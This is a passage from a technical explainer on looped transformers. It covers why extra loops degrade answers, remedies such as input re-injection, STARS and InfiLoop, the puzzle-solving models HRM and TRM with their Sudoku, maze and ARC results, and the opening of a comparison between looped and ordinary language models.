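The same study compared the layers within a loop with those of an ordinary transformer. In most of the models, each loop goes through the same stages as a comparable ordinary model, or only the middle stages if separate layers handle the start and end. In Ouro, the last layers of a loop bring the state close to a next-token prediction, and the first layers of the next loop turn it back into a more general representation, so each loop resembles another full reading of the text. These measurements don't track intermediate results, so they are compatible both with refining an answer and with taking one more step along a chain.

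In a controlled experiment, researchers trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops and set by hand how much of the old state carried over. When a quarter carried over, the models predicted text equally well far beyond 16 loops. When all of it carried over, the state kept growing and predictions got worse. A stable state therefore keeps extra loops from hurting predictions, but doesn't necessarily make them useful. A model at a fixed point can't take further steps along a chain, and the researchers leave open whether settling there helps or restricts reasoning.

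### Do the results carry over to language models?

The evidence so far for a step-by-step process in language models is weak. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's hidden states in two ways and found little sign of one. Sesodia and colleagues suggest the decoding may have missed it. In their own models, the output layer showed every link in only one run for each loop count, while probes recovered the links in most runs. They also suggest Huginn's training, with random loop counts and truncated backpropagation, may have prevented a regular pace. Random loop counts alone can't be the reason, since Liang and colleagues' random-loop model still developed a front.

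Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a more elaborate decoder that estimates how a hidden state affects later ones. They gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In the first loop the readout gave words such as "footwear", in the second it gave "Italy", and the last two loops kept it. For an easier question, the readout already gave the answer, Paris, after one loop. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in the fourth loop. Harder questions thus take more loops, as they do in the small models.

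The two language models maintain their results differently from the small models. Ouro rebuilds an idea such as "Italy" in each loop, so an experimenter has to intervene in every remaining loop to change it. Ouro's training may encourage this, because it requires a usable prediction at the end of every loop.

Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the re-injected input, which makes it appear to hold the answer through all 16 loops. When Wang and Reid removed the input halfway through, the answer disappeared within one loop. When they replaced it with the input from a similar question, Huginn always switched to the new question's answer, even with only about four loops left. Its hidden state retains information for roughly two loops. That is long enough to pass a result to the next step of a chain, but an outer operator or a finished branch of a nested expression would have to be retained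 longer or recomputed.

The quick switch also suggests that Huginn didn't need most of its loops for these questions. If working through a chain had taken 12 loops, four would not have been enough to start again. But the questions were as simple as naming the capital of the country famous for sushi, so they can't show how Huginn would handle ten dependent lookups.

The small models trained under unusually favourable conditions. Their problems had a correct value at every step, and most of the models trained on chains of every length up to the maximum. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that a regular pace would develop without these conditions, which ordinary text doesn't provide. The largest models in their experiments and in those of Zhang and colleagues had about 26 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Huginn's 3.5 billion. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*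 (2026) notes that studies of the internals of looped language models cover only a few models each, mostly Huginn and Ouro.

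## Why do extra loops eventually spoil the answer?

Training rarely produces an exact algorithm, and every extra loop repeats the block's small errors. The hidden state may then drift until the output layer can't decode it, lose information about the problem, or settle on a wrong answer. Supplying the input at every loop prevents much of this, and so does a block that shrinks errors from earlier loops. These remedies work best once the model has reached an answer. Until then, the hidden state must keep changing, and some ways of stabilizing the loop erase information that the remaining steps need.

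### Overthinking and the first remedies

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this loss of accuracy overthinking. They trained looped convolutional networks like those of Schwarzschild and colleagues with at most 30 loops, and they found two remedies. One is input re-injection, which they call recall. The other is progressive training, which discourages behaviour tied to a particular loop, such as a step that the network carries out only on the fifth. Each training step goes as follows:

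1. The program draws a random number n and runs the network for n loops without tracking gradients.
2. It continues from the resulting state for k more loops, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30.
3. It computes the loss on the output and backpropagates through the last k loops only.

The network therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it receives, even one with errors. For mazes and chess puzzles, Bansal and colleagues combined this loss with the ordinary loss from a full run of 30 loops.

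After training on 9 × 9 mazes, networks with recall solved 83% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, and adding progressive training raised this to 97%. Every network without recall failed. With 2,000 loops, the best networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. On running parity, networks trained on 32-bit strings were tested on 512-bit strings. Those with recall got about 97% right with or without progressive training, but progressive training halved the number of loops they needed, to about 200. Chess required both recall and progressive training, since networks missing either one lost much of their accuracy after about 70 loops.

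To test what recall does, Bansal and colleagues let a network work on one maze for 50 loops and then replaced its hidden state with one from a different maze. A network with recall went back to solving the maze in its input, while one without recall kept the solution to the other maze. Networks with recall even solved the maze again after the researchers set the whole hidden state to zero.

These tasks suit the remedies well, because a maze can be solved by repeating a simple local rule and a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. On the lookup chains of Kohli and colleagues, however, re-injection did not stop the model's confidence from falling as it ran more loops.

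### A small bias in a graph algorithm

Yang and colleagues worked out exactly how extra loops ruin the answer in their simplified model of graph connectivity. The model's input is a matrix P that describes a random walk on the graph, with one row per vertex. On a path, the walker moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays put. The entries of P^m give the chance of getting from one vertex to another in m steps. After many steps the walker is equally likely to be anywhere on its own path but cannot have reached another path, so a high power of P shows which vertices are connected.

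With ideal weights, each loop cubes the matrix, which takes the walk from one step to 3, then 9, then 27. The trained model instead computes a mixture,

H(t) = q(t)·P^(3^t) + (1 − q(t))·E

where every entry of E is 1/N for a graph with N vertices. E describes a walker who could be anywhere in the graph, including on paths it can't reach. The weight q starts at 1. Because P·E and E·E both equal E, cubing the mixture only cubes q, and the trained weights then multiply it by γ:

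q(t+1) = γ·q(t)³, so q(t) = γ^((3^t − 1)/2)

If γ were exactly 1, q would stay at 1 and extra loops would never do harm. But training with K loops minimizes

½·[c·(1 − q(K))² + δ·q(K)²]

The first term penalizes the model for mixing separate components, and the second for incomplete spreading within each component. As before, c is one less than the average number of components, and δ measures how far the exact walk is from finished after K loops. The minimum is at q(K) = c/(c + δ), slightly below 1, which gives the value of γ quoted earlier. This value is the best compromise at K loops, but every later loop cubes q again, until nearly all the weight is on E and the model predicts that every vertex is connected to every other.

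### Short paths in training, long paths in the test

In Yang and colleagues' illustration, the training graph consists of eight paths with four vertices each, so N = 32 and c = 7. Training with three loops gives δ = 0.0015 and γ = 0.99998, while training with two loops gives δ = 0.46 and γ = 0.984. The test graph has two paths of 16 vertices. The model classifies vertices i and j as connected if H_ij / √(H_ii·H_jj) exceeds a threshold τ, here 0.5.

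The theorem guarantees a completely correct answer after T loops if the number of steps in the walk, 3^T, lies between two limits:

lower limit = ln(s·(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) / (−ln ρ)

upper limit = 1 + (3^K − 1)·ln(1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)) / ln(1 + δ/c)

Here s is the size of the largest component, 16, and ρ is the fraction of the slowest-fading unevenness that survives each step of the walk. For a 16-vertex path, ρ is 0.9904, so the lower limit is 401 steps, or 5.46 loops. After training with three loops, the upper limit is about 129,000 steps, or 10.71 loops, so any count from 6 to 10 is safe. After training with two loops, the upper limit is 138 steps, or 4.49 loops, which is below the lower limit, so the theorem guarantees no safe loop count.

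The formula for H also gives the scores themselves. The two ends of a path are the hardest pair to connect, so the table shows their score alongside the highest score for any two vertices on different paths:

| Test loops | Trained with 3 loops: ends of one path | Trained with 3 loops: different paths | Trained with 2 loops: ends of one path | Trained with 2 loops: different paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
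| 4 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After training with three loops, the model answers correctly with 5 to 10 test loops, which is one more loop count than the theorem guarantees. After training with two loops, no number of test loops works, because with four the model still misses the connection between the ends of a path, and with five it already joins the two separate paths.

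One extra loop in training makes this much difference because of the length of the training paths. A four-vertex path needs 2.5 loops by the formula for the lower limit. Two loops stop too early, while three nearly finish the walk and leave little error for training to compensate for.

Yang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose the model trains with K loops and the hardest training graph needs H. When H and the guaranteed gain are both large, the number of extra test loops the theorem guarantees grows in proportion to H·3^(K−H), so each additional training loop roughly triples that number. In experiments on random graphs with 128 vertices, accuracy rose and then fell as test loops increased, and the range of successful loop counts widened as training loops increased from two to four.

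Training with many loops can also fail because γ changes too little. When γ started at 0.96, models trained with up to four loops reached the best value, but those trained with six or eight stayed near 0.96 on the same computing budget. When γ started at 0.999, all of the models solved the hardest test graphs, but a model that starts so close to the exact algorithm can already solve hard graphs before training.

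The theorem covers only this simplified model, so it gives one precise mechanism for overthinking but does not show that larger transformers fail in the same way. It also explains why perfect accuracy at the training depth is poor evidence that a model will stay accurate when run for more loops.

### Why the input has to come back

When q is close to 0, the graph model's hidden state is nearly E, whatever the graph was. E is a fixed point, but it contains no information about the problem, and the model receives the graph only once. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that looped networks without re-injection generally have this weakness.

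The fixed points of such a network don't depend on the input. Labovich proves that for almost all weights they are isolated points, so the input can affect only which of them the loop reaches. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the block computes

h(t+1) = tanh(2·h(t))

Every positive starting value ends at 0.96 and every negative one at −0.96, so only the sign of the input survives. With re-injection, a block could instead compute

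h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + e

which settles at 2e, a different fixed point for every input.

Isolated fixed points could work in principle, because a puzzle such as sudoku also has a finite number of possible solutions. The stronger objection is that such a network is hard to train. If the block shrinks small differences, the gradient vanishes over many loops, so training gets almost no signal about how the answer should depend on the input. If the block enlarges differences, the loop moves away from the fixed point. Re-injection avoids both problems. In the example above, a change in e changes the result by twice as much, however long the loop runs.

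Labovich argues that a useful fixed point has to attract nearby states, vary with the input, and arise from a broad range of weights. The last requirement, which Labovich calls geometry, concerns how easily training finds such weights. This may partly explain why identical training gives such different results on binary addition. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* found the same instability both when all runs had the same starting weights and when all runs had the same order of training data.

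Outer normalization, which rescales the running vector itself as Huginn does, widens the range of suitable weights. Labovich tested this with single-layer transformers on running parity, sudoku and chess, using progressive training with up to 30 loops and then running the models for 500. No model without re-injection solved any 512-bit parity problem. Among models with re-injection, the best with outer normalization beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on hard sudokus and 4.5 on hard chess puzzles, while both kinds reached almost perfect accuracy on parity.

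Where the input enters the loop also matters. One design mixes it into the running vector, while another passes the old vector on unchanged and feeds the input only to the attention and feed-forward parts. Without outer normalization, the second design did not reach a fixed point in any of the sudoku runs that Labovich checked for convergence. Passing the old vector on unchanged helps ordinary deep networks train, but in a loop it also preserves old errors.

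Meeting the requirements does not guarantee a correct answer. One of Labovich's models settled into a stable state on four of the five easier sudokus checked, but solved none of the hard ones. The analysis also applies only near a fixed point, so it can't show that the loop will reach that point from its starting state.

### Penalizing growing errors in Ouro

Overthinking also affects language models. On five sets of mathematics problems, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro averages 67.4% with four loops, the number it was trained with, and 55.1% with eight. Yang, Han and colleagues looked for the cause in much smaller models that add four-digit numbers (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, 2026).

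Single-layer models were trained with four loops and then run for more loops. Without outer normalization, the hidden state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. With outer normalization, the state stayed bounded but settled at values that gave wrong answers. These models received the input only once, which may be why outer normalization helped less than in Labovich's tests. Training with random loop counts delayed the collapse considerably. A penalty on the change from one loop to the next had almost no effect.

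Their method, STARS, penalizes the block for enlarging small changes to the hidden state. The matrix J describes how a small change in h(t) affects h(t+1). If the largest eigenvalue of J at a fixed point has size below 1, small errors there die out. Finding that eigenvalue exactly would take far too much computation for a language model, so STARS estimates it. It sends a random change through the block once to find a direction in which the block tends to stretch errors, then measures the stretch in that direction. The estimate is rough for any one text, but Yang, Han and colleagues report that it is good enough when averaged over many. They combine the penalty with random loop counts.

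On the addition task, accuracy then stayed at 100% for every loop count tested. For Ouro, they fine-tuned the model on 400,000 mathematics problems and compared STARS with ordinary fine-tuning:

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

STARS halves the drop in score between four and eight loops, from 17.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 8.6. Eight loops still do worse than two, so STARS does not make additional loops useful.

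STARS may also weaken the model's other abilities. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) reproduced STARS on the same Ouro model and confirmed that it reduces the loss on GSM8K. But scores dropped substantially on several less mathematical tests, especially MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense. The paper proposes a competing method, and it used its own reimplementation of STARS because the released code was incomplete. The competing method did better than STARS on all five tests and took about a third of the training time.

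### Fixed-Point Reasoners

A model can also have convergence built into its architecture. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, do this by shrinking the old state before adding the input again:

h(t+1) = α·B(h(t)) + β·e

The factors α and β are learned, and α starts out small. The layers inside the block also shrink the running vector before adding to it. If the block enlarges the difference between two states by at most a factor of λ, and α·λ is below 1, the loop converges to the same fixed point from every starting state. But too small an α would limit what the model can compute, so training may adjust it, and convergence is then no longer certain.

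Some states circle around a fixed point without reaching it. Suppose that each loop multiplies the error by −1.2. An error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and keeps growing as it changes sign. Damping moves the state only part of the way towards the block's output:

h(t+1) = η·F(h(t)) + (1 − η)·h(t)

Here F stands for the whole undamped update. With η = 0.5, each loop multiplies the error by 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 = −0.1, so the error soon disappears. Damping doesn't move the fixed point, because a state that F leaves unchanged also stays the same under the damped update. Damping can't help if the error grows without changing sign. For example, it reduces a multiplier of 1.2 only to 1.1, so the error still grows.

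The model reduces η whenever the state stops getting closer to a fixed point, and it stops looping when the relative change falls below a threshold. Movahedi and colleagues trained it to track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects in sequences of 32 and tested it on sequences of 128. They compared it with TRM, the small puzzle-solving network, and with versions of TRM that have an extra convolution to combine neighbouring positions:

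| Model | 60 possible rearrangements | All 120 rearrangements |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| TRM with convolution | 91.4% | 97.2% |
| TRM with convolution and learned halting | 65.3% | 96.2% |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The Fixed-Point Reasoner used more loops on longer sequences without a separately trained halting rule. It solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and 87.0% of those in Maze-Hard, two standard tests for such networks.

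The method's halting rule detects when the state has settled, which can happen even if the answer is wrong. In one sudoku test, Movahedi and colleagues replaced their scaling with outer normalization. The two versions settled about equally well, but the one with outer normalization stopped improving after roughly half as much computation and ended with lower accuracy. All of these tests use artificial problems, so they don't show whether the method would help a language model.

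### Settling and advancing

A model should settle at a fixed point only once the answer is complete. Settling is a mistake when the process has to keep changing, as in Rule 30, where each row of bits is replaced by the next, or when the model is still in the middle of a lookup chain.

Still, both kinds of task need errors to shrink, which can happen while the state keeps changing. Suppose two hidden states represent the same row of bits but differ slightly because of an earlier error. After the next loop, both should represent the next row and differ by less. Kavuncu and Hafez describe this as contraction towards the set of valid states rather than a single point.

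A looped transformer trained on Rule 30 with the Fixed-Point Reasoners' scaling, making one update per loop, kept about 14% of the old state at each loop. It got 99.95% of rows entirely right after 60 updates, five times its training depth. It did equally well without input re-injection, whereas a model with re-injection but no scaling failed after 19 to 25 updates. Each new row in Rule 30 depends only on the current one, so re-injecting the first row doesn't help. The scaling evidently worked by removing errors, since a state that stopped changing would have given wrong rows.

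Kavuncu and Hafez also deliberately damaged the hidden state at the sixth loop. Immediately afterwards, the output layer could almost always still read the correct row, but later rows often went wrong, much like the readable but unusable states in lookup-chain models. A wrong row can never turn back into the right one, so the most a model can do is resume applying the rule correctly to the row it has. In the six designs that reliably worked at 60 updates, between 52% and 94% of the runs that went wrong resumed applying the rule correctly, compared with at most 10% in the three designs with neither fading nor a separate memory.

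Fading is safe only if the block keeps rewriting the information it needs, as it does in Rule 30. In Yang and colleagues' graph model, the information about the graph fades and nothing restores it.

### A memory that fades selectively

The same scaling did badly when the model had to remember. After training on up to 20 updates of Rule 30, it could recall only 40.0% of the earlier rows, compared with 53.8% for a plain looped transformer. LSTM-UT addresses this with its separate memory, m, which it updates at every loop:

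m(t+1) = f·m(t) + i·w

h(t+1) = B(h(t)) + o·tanh(m(t+1))

The vector w is the proposed new content. The gates f, i and o contain numbers between 0 and 1, which control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of w to write and how much of the memory to read. The model recomputes the gates in each loop from the hidden state before and after the block, so it can keep some information while discarding the rest. The design comes from the LSTM, a recurrent network introduced in the 1990s.

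The forget gate, f, is needed even when the task is only to produce the next row. When Kavuncu and Hafez removed it, so that the memory never faded, only two of five runs still worked at 60 updates. A simpler model with a gate on the block's output, but no separate memory, recalled 70.5% of earlier rows, slightly more than LSTM-UT's 67.6%, but it was not reliably accurate beyond 23 updates. Making its state fade at a fixed rate reduced its recall to 53.0%. LSTM-UT was the only design that did well on both tasks.

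The model uses its memory to store earlier rows. Setting the memory to zero just before the question reduced recall to 38.7%. In one run, replacing it with the memory from another input made the model return that input's row from two updates earlier in 99.6% of cases. The model kept other rows in the ordinary hidden state, and which rows it kept there varied between runs. The evidence comes from one artificial task, with three training runs per design for recall. The models with gates recalled individual bits with over 95% accuracy for rows up to seven to nine updates back, compared with four or five for the plain looped model. None of the models could reliably recall the oldest rows.

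## How well do small looped networks solve hard puzzles?

Looped networks with fewer than 30 million parameters can solve most of the sudokus and mazes in two hard test sets after training on about 1,000 puzzles of each kind. They revise a complete draft of the answer in every loop, so they can correct earlier mistakes. In 2025 they also beat many large language models on ARC, a collection of grid puzzles, but general models have since overtaken them by a wide margin.

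### Refining a whole answer

In a lookup chain, the question fixes the order of the steps, and one wrong entity usually ruins the rest. A sudoku leaves the order to the solver, who has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. On a hard puzzle the simple deductions soon run out, and the solver must guess a digit, follow the consequences and go back if they lead to a contradiction. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test set Sudoku-Extreme and measured its difficulty by how many guesses a fast conventional program had to take back, which averaged 22 per puzzle.

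In Sudoku, a looped network can keep a guess for every cell in its hidden state and revise all of them in each loop, so it can correct earlier mistakes. If a row contains two 7s, for example, at least one is wrong, and a later loop can change it. A network can also revise its guesses in Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 grid, a path that is always more than 110 steps long. It can mark several routes at once and then remove the dead ends.

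Each ARC task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, such as extending every diagonal line to the edge. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. A network can draw a rough output and correct it. But it can't find errors by checking the finished grid alone, as it could with a sudoku, so refinement helps only if the network has the right rule.

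### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, comes from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and has 27 million parameters. It consists of two four-layer transformers, f and g, which update two hidden states at different speeds:

z ← f(z + y + x), twice

y ← g(y + z), once

Here x is the embedded puzzle. Wang and colleagues describe the slow network, g, as planning and the fast one, f, as working out the details, by analogy with brain regions that operate on different timescales. In each segment, HRM runs this cycle twice, which makes six updates, or 24 layers. The output layer then produces an answer from y, and the next segment continues from the same y and z. With the maximum of 16 segments, the effective depth is 384.

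Training adjusts the weights after every segment, but backpropagates through only the last update of each network. Wang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the states are close to a fixed point by then. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects that a few updates are unlikely to bring them that close, and notes that the states were still changing in Wang and colleagues' own example, which used more updates. During training, a learned halting rule moves on to a new puzzle early, after fewer than two segments on average for Sudoku-Extreme. At test time, HRM runs all 16 segments.

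The training set for Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 puzzles, each with 1,000 altered copies that still obey the rules, for instance with all the 3s and 8s swapped, so the network sees about a million grids. HRM solved 55.0% of roughly 423,000 test sudokus and 74.5% of 1,000 test mazes. An eight-layer transformer of the same size that answered in a single pass solved none of them. With 3.8 million training puzzles, the single-pass transformer still solved only 16.9% of the sudokus, while HRM solved nearly all of them.

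Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's drafts at intermediate steps. On a sudoku, the drafts looked like a search that tries digits and backtracks, while on an ARC task they improved steadily. These are individual examples, and a less systematic process could produce similar drafts. According to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), Ren and Liu argue that HRM makes structured guesses.

### ARC Prize's ablation

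HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks, it scored 32%, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on 120 hidden tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

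They first replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of HRM's, although HRM used more computation. The outer loop of repeated segments mattered far more than the two-speed design. Going from one segment to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. A transformer that runs for many segments on its own output is itself a looped transformer, so this result doesn't count against looping.

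On ARC, the outer loop also seems to help mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but run for only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Running the first model for more segments at test time added less.

ARC Prize found another reason for caution in HRM's training data, which include the demonstration pairs from the test tasks, though not the answers. HRM gives each altered version of each task its own learned code. At test time it receives only this code and the input grid, so it must have learned the rule during training, and it can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. When ARC Prize trained HRM on just the demonstrations from the 400 test tasks, without 560 other tasks, accuracy fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the score came from fitting the test tasks. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that including the demonstrations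 in the input had worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but that the codes worked significantly better on ARC's small dataset. The developers kept HRM's two-speed design for *HRM-Text* (2026), a language model.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces both of HRM's transformers with a single two-layer network:

z ← f(z + y + x), six times

y ← f(y + z), once

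The state y holds the current answer, and z holds the information the network needs to improve it. The same weights can update both because the input includes the puzzle, x, only when the network is updating z. Each segment repeats this round three times, for 2 × 7 × 3 = 42 layers, and 16 segments give an effective depth of 672. Backpropagation covers the entire last round instead of only its last two updates.

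The best version for sudoku has 5 million parameters and no attention. It mixes information between cells with fixed learned weights, which is practical because the grid always has 81 cells. It solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested what each choice contributed:

| Version | Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| Four layers, three updates of z per round | 79.5% |
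| Attention instead of fixed mixing | 74.7% |
| Two rounds with two updates of z each | 73.7% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| Backpropagation through the last two updates only | 56.5% |

Backpropagation makes the largest difference. Four layers do worse than two. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting on so few puzzles, but acknowledges that no theory supports that explanation yet. The benefit of a second state, y, also has more than one explanation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a related design, SRM, that replaces y with an extra input computed once per segment, based on the conjecture that y helps by giving the network access to earlier steps.

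The inner loops matter much more here than in ARC Prize's ablation. TRM's accuracy was 63.2% with one round and two updates of z per segment, and 87.4% with three rounds of six updates. The two ablations probably differ because the puzzles do. Wang and colleagues had already found that more computation helped HRM on sudoku but hardly at all on ARC, where most solutions need only a few transformations. More inner loops don't always help TRM, whose accuracy fell to 84.2% with four rounds of eight updates.

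A design that suits one puzzle can fail on another. TRM without attention solved none of the mazes, while TRM with attention solved 85.3%. TRM was also trained on rotated and reflected copies of the mazes, and HRM was not. Results vary between training runs. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) used TRM's public code to train models that scored 84.1% on sudoku and 84.7% on mazes, so gaps of two or three points between published systems may only reflect this variation.

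### InfiLoop's connection across loops

In TRM, each new output of the block completely replaces the old state, so one bad loop can erase a correct solution. Li, Muhtar and colleagues observed this form of overthinking in a TRM with attention (*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, 2026). Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. Their own model, InfiLoop, reached 90.9% at that depth. Of the puzzles both models solved in the first 36 rounds, TRM no longer solved 19.7% after another 36 rounds, while InfiLoop still solved them all.

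InfiLoop has 7 million parameters and keeps TRM's nested loops, but it treats each output of the block as a proposal, p(t), and moves the state only part of the way towards it:

h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t)·(p(t) − h(t−1))

The step size γ(t) depends on how the new proposal compares with earlier ones. A learned scoring vector gives each proposal a positive weight w(t), and the model keeps a running total W(t) in which old weights fade:

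W(t) = w(t) + β·W(t−1)

γ(t) = w(t) / W(t)

In the trained sudoku model, β is about 0.44. If every proposal had the same weight, γ would settle at 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. But the weights differ greatly. The median score was 7.25 for proposals that decoded to a correct board and 2.75 for those with 20 wrong cells. The weight is the exponential of the score, so a correct board gets about e^4.5, or 90, times as much. Here is what would happen if the network found the solution and then produced a series of bad proposals:

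| Loop | Proposal | Weight | Step size γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 wrong cells | 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Correct | 90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 20 wrong cells | 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 20 wrong cells | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 wrong cells | 1 | 0.11 |

The state moves almost all the way to the correct board and then hardly responds to the bad proposals. This resistance fades within a few more loops unless the block produces good proposals again. The model computes the weights separately for each position, so it can keep one cell nearly unchanged while it changes another. It needs to store only a weighted sum and W, however many loops it runs.

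InfiLoop is also less likely than TRM to overwrite correct digits in a partial solution. Of the cells each model had filled in correctly by round 36, TRM changed 20.9% to a wrong digit at least once in the next 36 rounds, and InfiLoop changed 2.4%. When Li and colleagues disturbed InfiLoop's state by up to 30% of its size, every solved puzzle stayed solved.

In real runs, the step size γ averaged about 0.40 during the search, jumped to 0.91 when the solution appeared and fell to 0.56 within six rounds. After that, the state stays in place mostly because the block keeps producing nearly the same board. Li and colleagues describe the state as frozen, but a step size of 0.56 does little to prevent changes.

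The scores account for only part of InfiLoop's advantage. A version trained with equal scores for all proposals, which averages them with fading weights, still got 84.1%, compared with 90.9% for the full model. The comparison with TRM also doesn't isolate the effect of the connection, because InfiLoop's block includes a small convolution that combines neighbouring cells. Movahedi and colleagues had found that adding a convolution to TRM greatly improved its results on a different task.

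### Beyond 20,000 layers

InfiLoop's training runs had an effective depth of at most 504, and its accuracy continued to rise far beyond that:

| Layers applied | InfiLoop | Fixed-Point Reasoner | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5% | – | – |
| 3,744 | 92.4% | 90.1% | – |
| 24,960 | 92.7% | 91.6% | 83.7% |

Staying accurate at almost 50 times the training depth is a strong result for stability, but the last 21,000 layers add only 0.3 points. The TRM in this table was trained with the original recipe and scored 73.6% in the standard test, so it apparently gained from extra loops instead of overthinking. The test sudokus come from the same collection as the training ones, so these gains reflect more time on puzzles of familiar difficulty, not depth extrapolation.

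The table covers a sample of the test puzzles. Li and colleagues' headline result for Sudoku-Extreme is higher, at 97.9%, but they do not say how many loops produced it. The published scores compare as follows, with two attempts per task on ARC:

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM without attention | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |
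| TRM with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed-Point Reasoner | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| InfiLoop | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

InfiLoop leads the Fixed-Point Reasoner by four mazes out of 1,000 on Maze-Hard. On ARC-AGI-2, a score of 13.6% is about 16 of 120 tasks. When Li and colleagues ran TRM's released model under their own procedure, it scored 4.6% instead of 7.8%, so differences of a few points on this benchmark can come from how the test is run. URM, a looped model with 14 million parameters, has a reported score of 16.0% with a single attempt.

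### Comparison with general models

When TRM appeared in October 2025, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, above the 4.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list much higher scores for newer models: 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. The average human test-taker gets 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

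The small networks' scores come from public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, whereas ARC Prize tests leading general models on hidden ones. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 90.4% on the hidden tasks (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize designed the two sets to be equally difficult, so the difference in tasks can't explain a gap of 80 points.

Wang and colleagues reported that the language models they tested scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme. Those models date from early 2025 and had no special training on the puzzles, while the small networks trained on nothing else. A conventional program can also solve these sudokus, so the notable result is that a network with so few weights learned to do it from 1,000 examples. Looping clearly helps, since single-pass networks of similar size fail completely. But a network trained on sudoku can't solve a maze, so each puzzle family needs its own training run.

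## Does looping improve large language models?

Looping improves a language model without adding parameters, and it usually helps more with reasoning than with recalling facts. But each loop takes more computation, and an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation generally predicts text better. Most published results are benchmark averages, which can't show whether looping lets a model handle deeper recursion.

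### Three ways to compare

Take a language model that runs a four-layer block six times. There are three natural rivals:

- **Equal parameters:** an ordinary model with four layers of the same width. It does about a sixth of the work per token, so the looped model ought to win.
- **Equal effective depth:** an ordinary model with 24 separate layers. At the same width it does the same work per token, but its layers hold six times as many weights.
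- **Equal computation:** any ordinary model whose training takes the same total arithmetic. It can spend this on more layers, wider layers or more text.

Developers who report that a looped model matches an ordinary one twice its size are usually measuring size in parameters. The looped model may still take more compute to train and run.

### Reasoning and memorized facts

Saunshi and colleagues pretrained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Their ordinary model had 24 layers and a billion parameters. They tested recall with closed-book questions and reading comprehension with open-book questions, which come with a passage. They also tested "reasoning primitives", which are short lists of variable assignments followed by a question about one variable's value.

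| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
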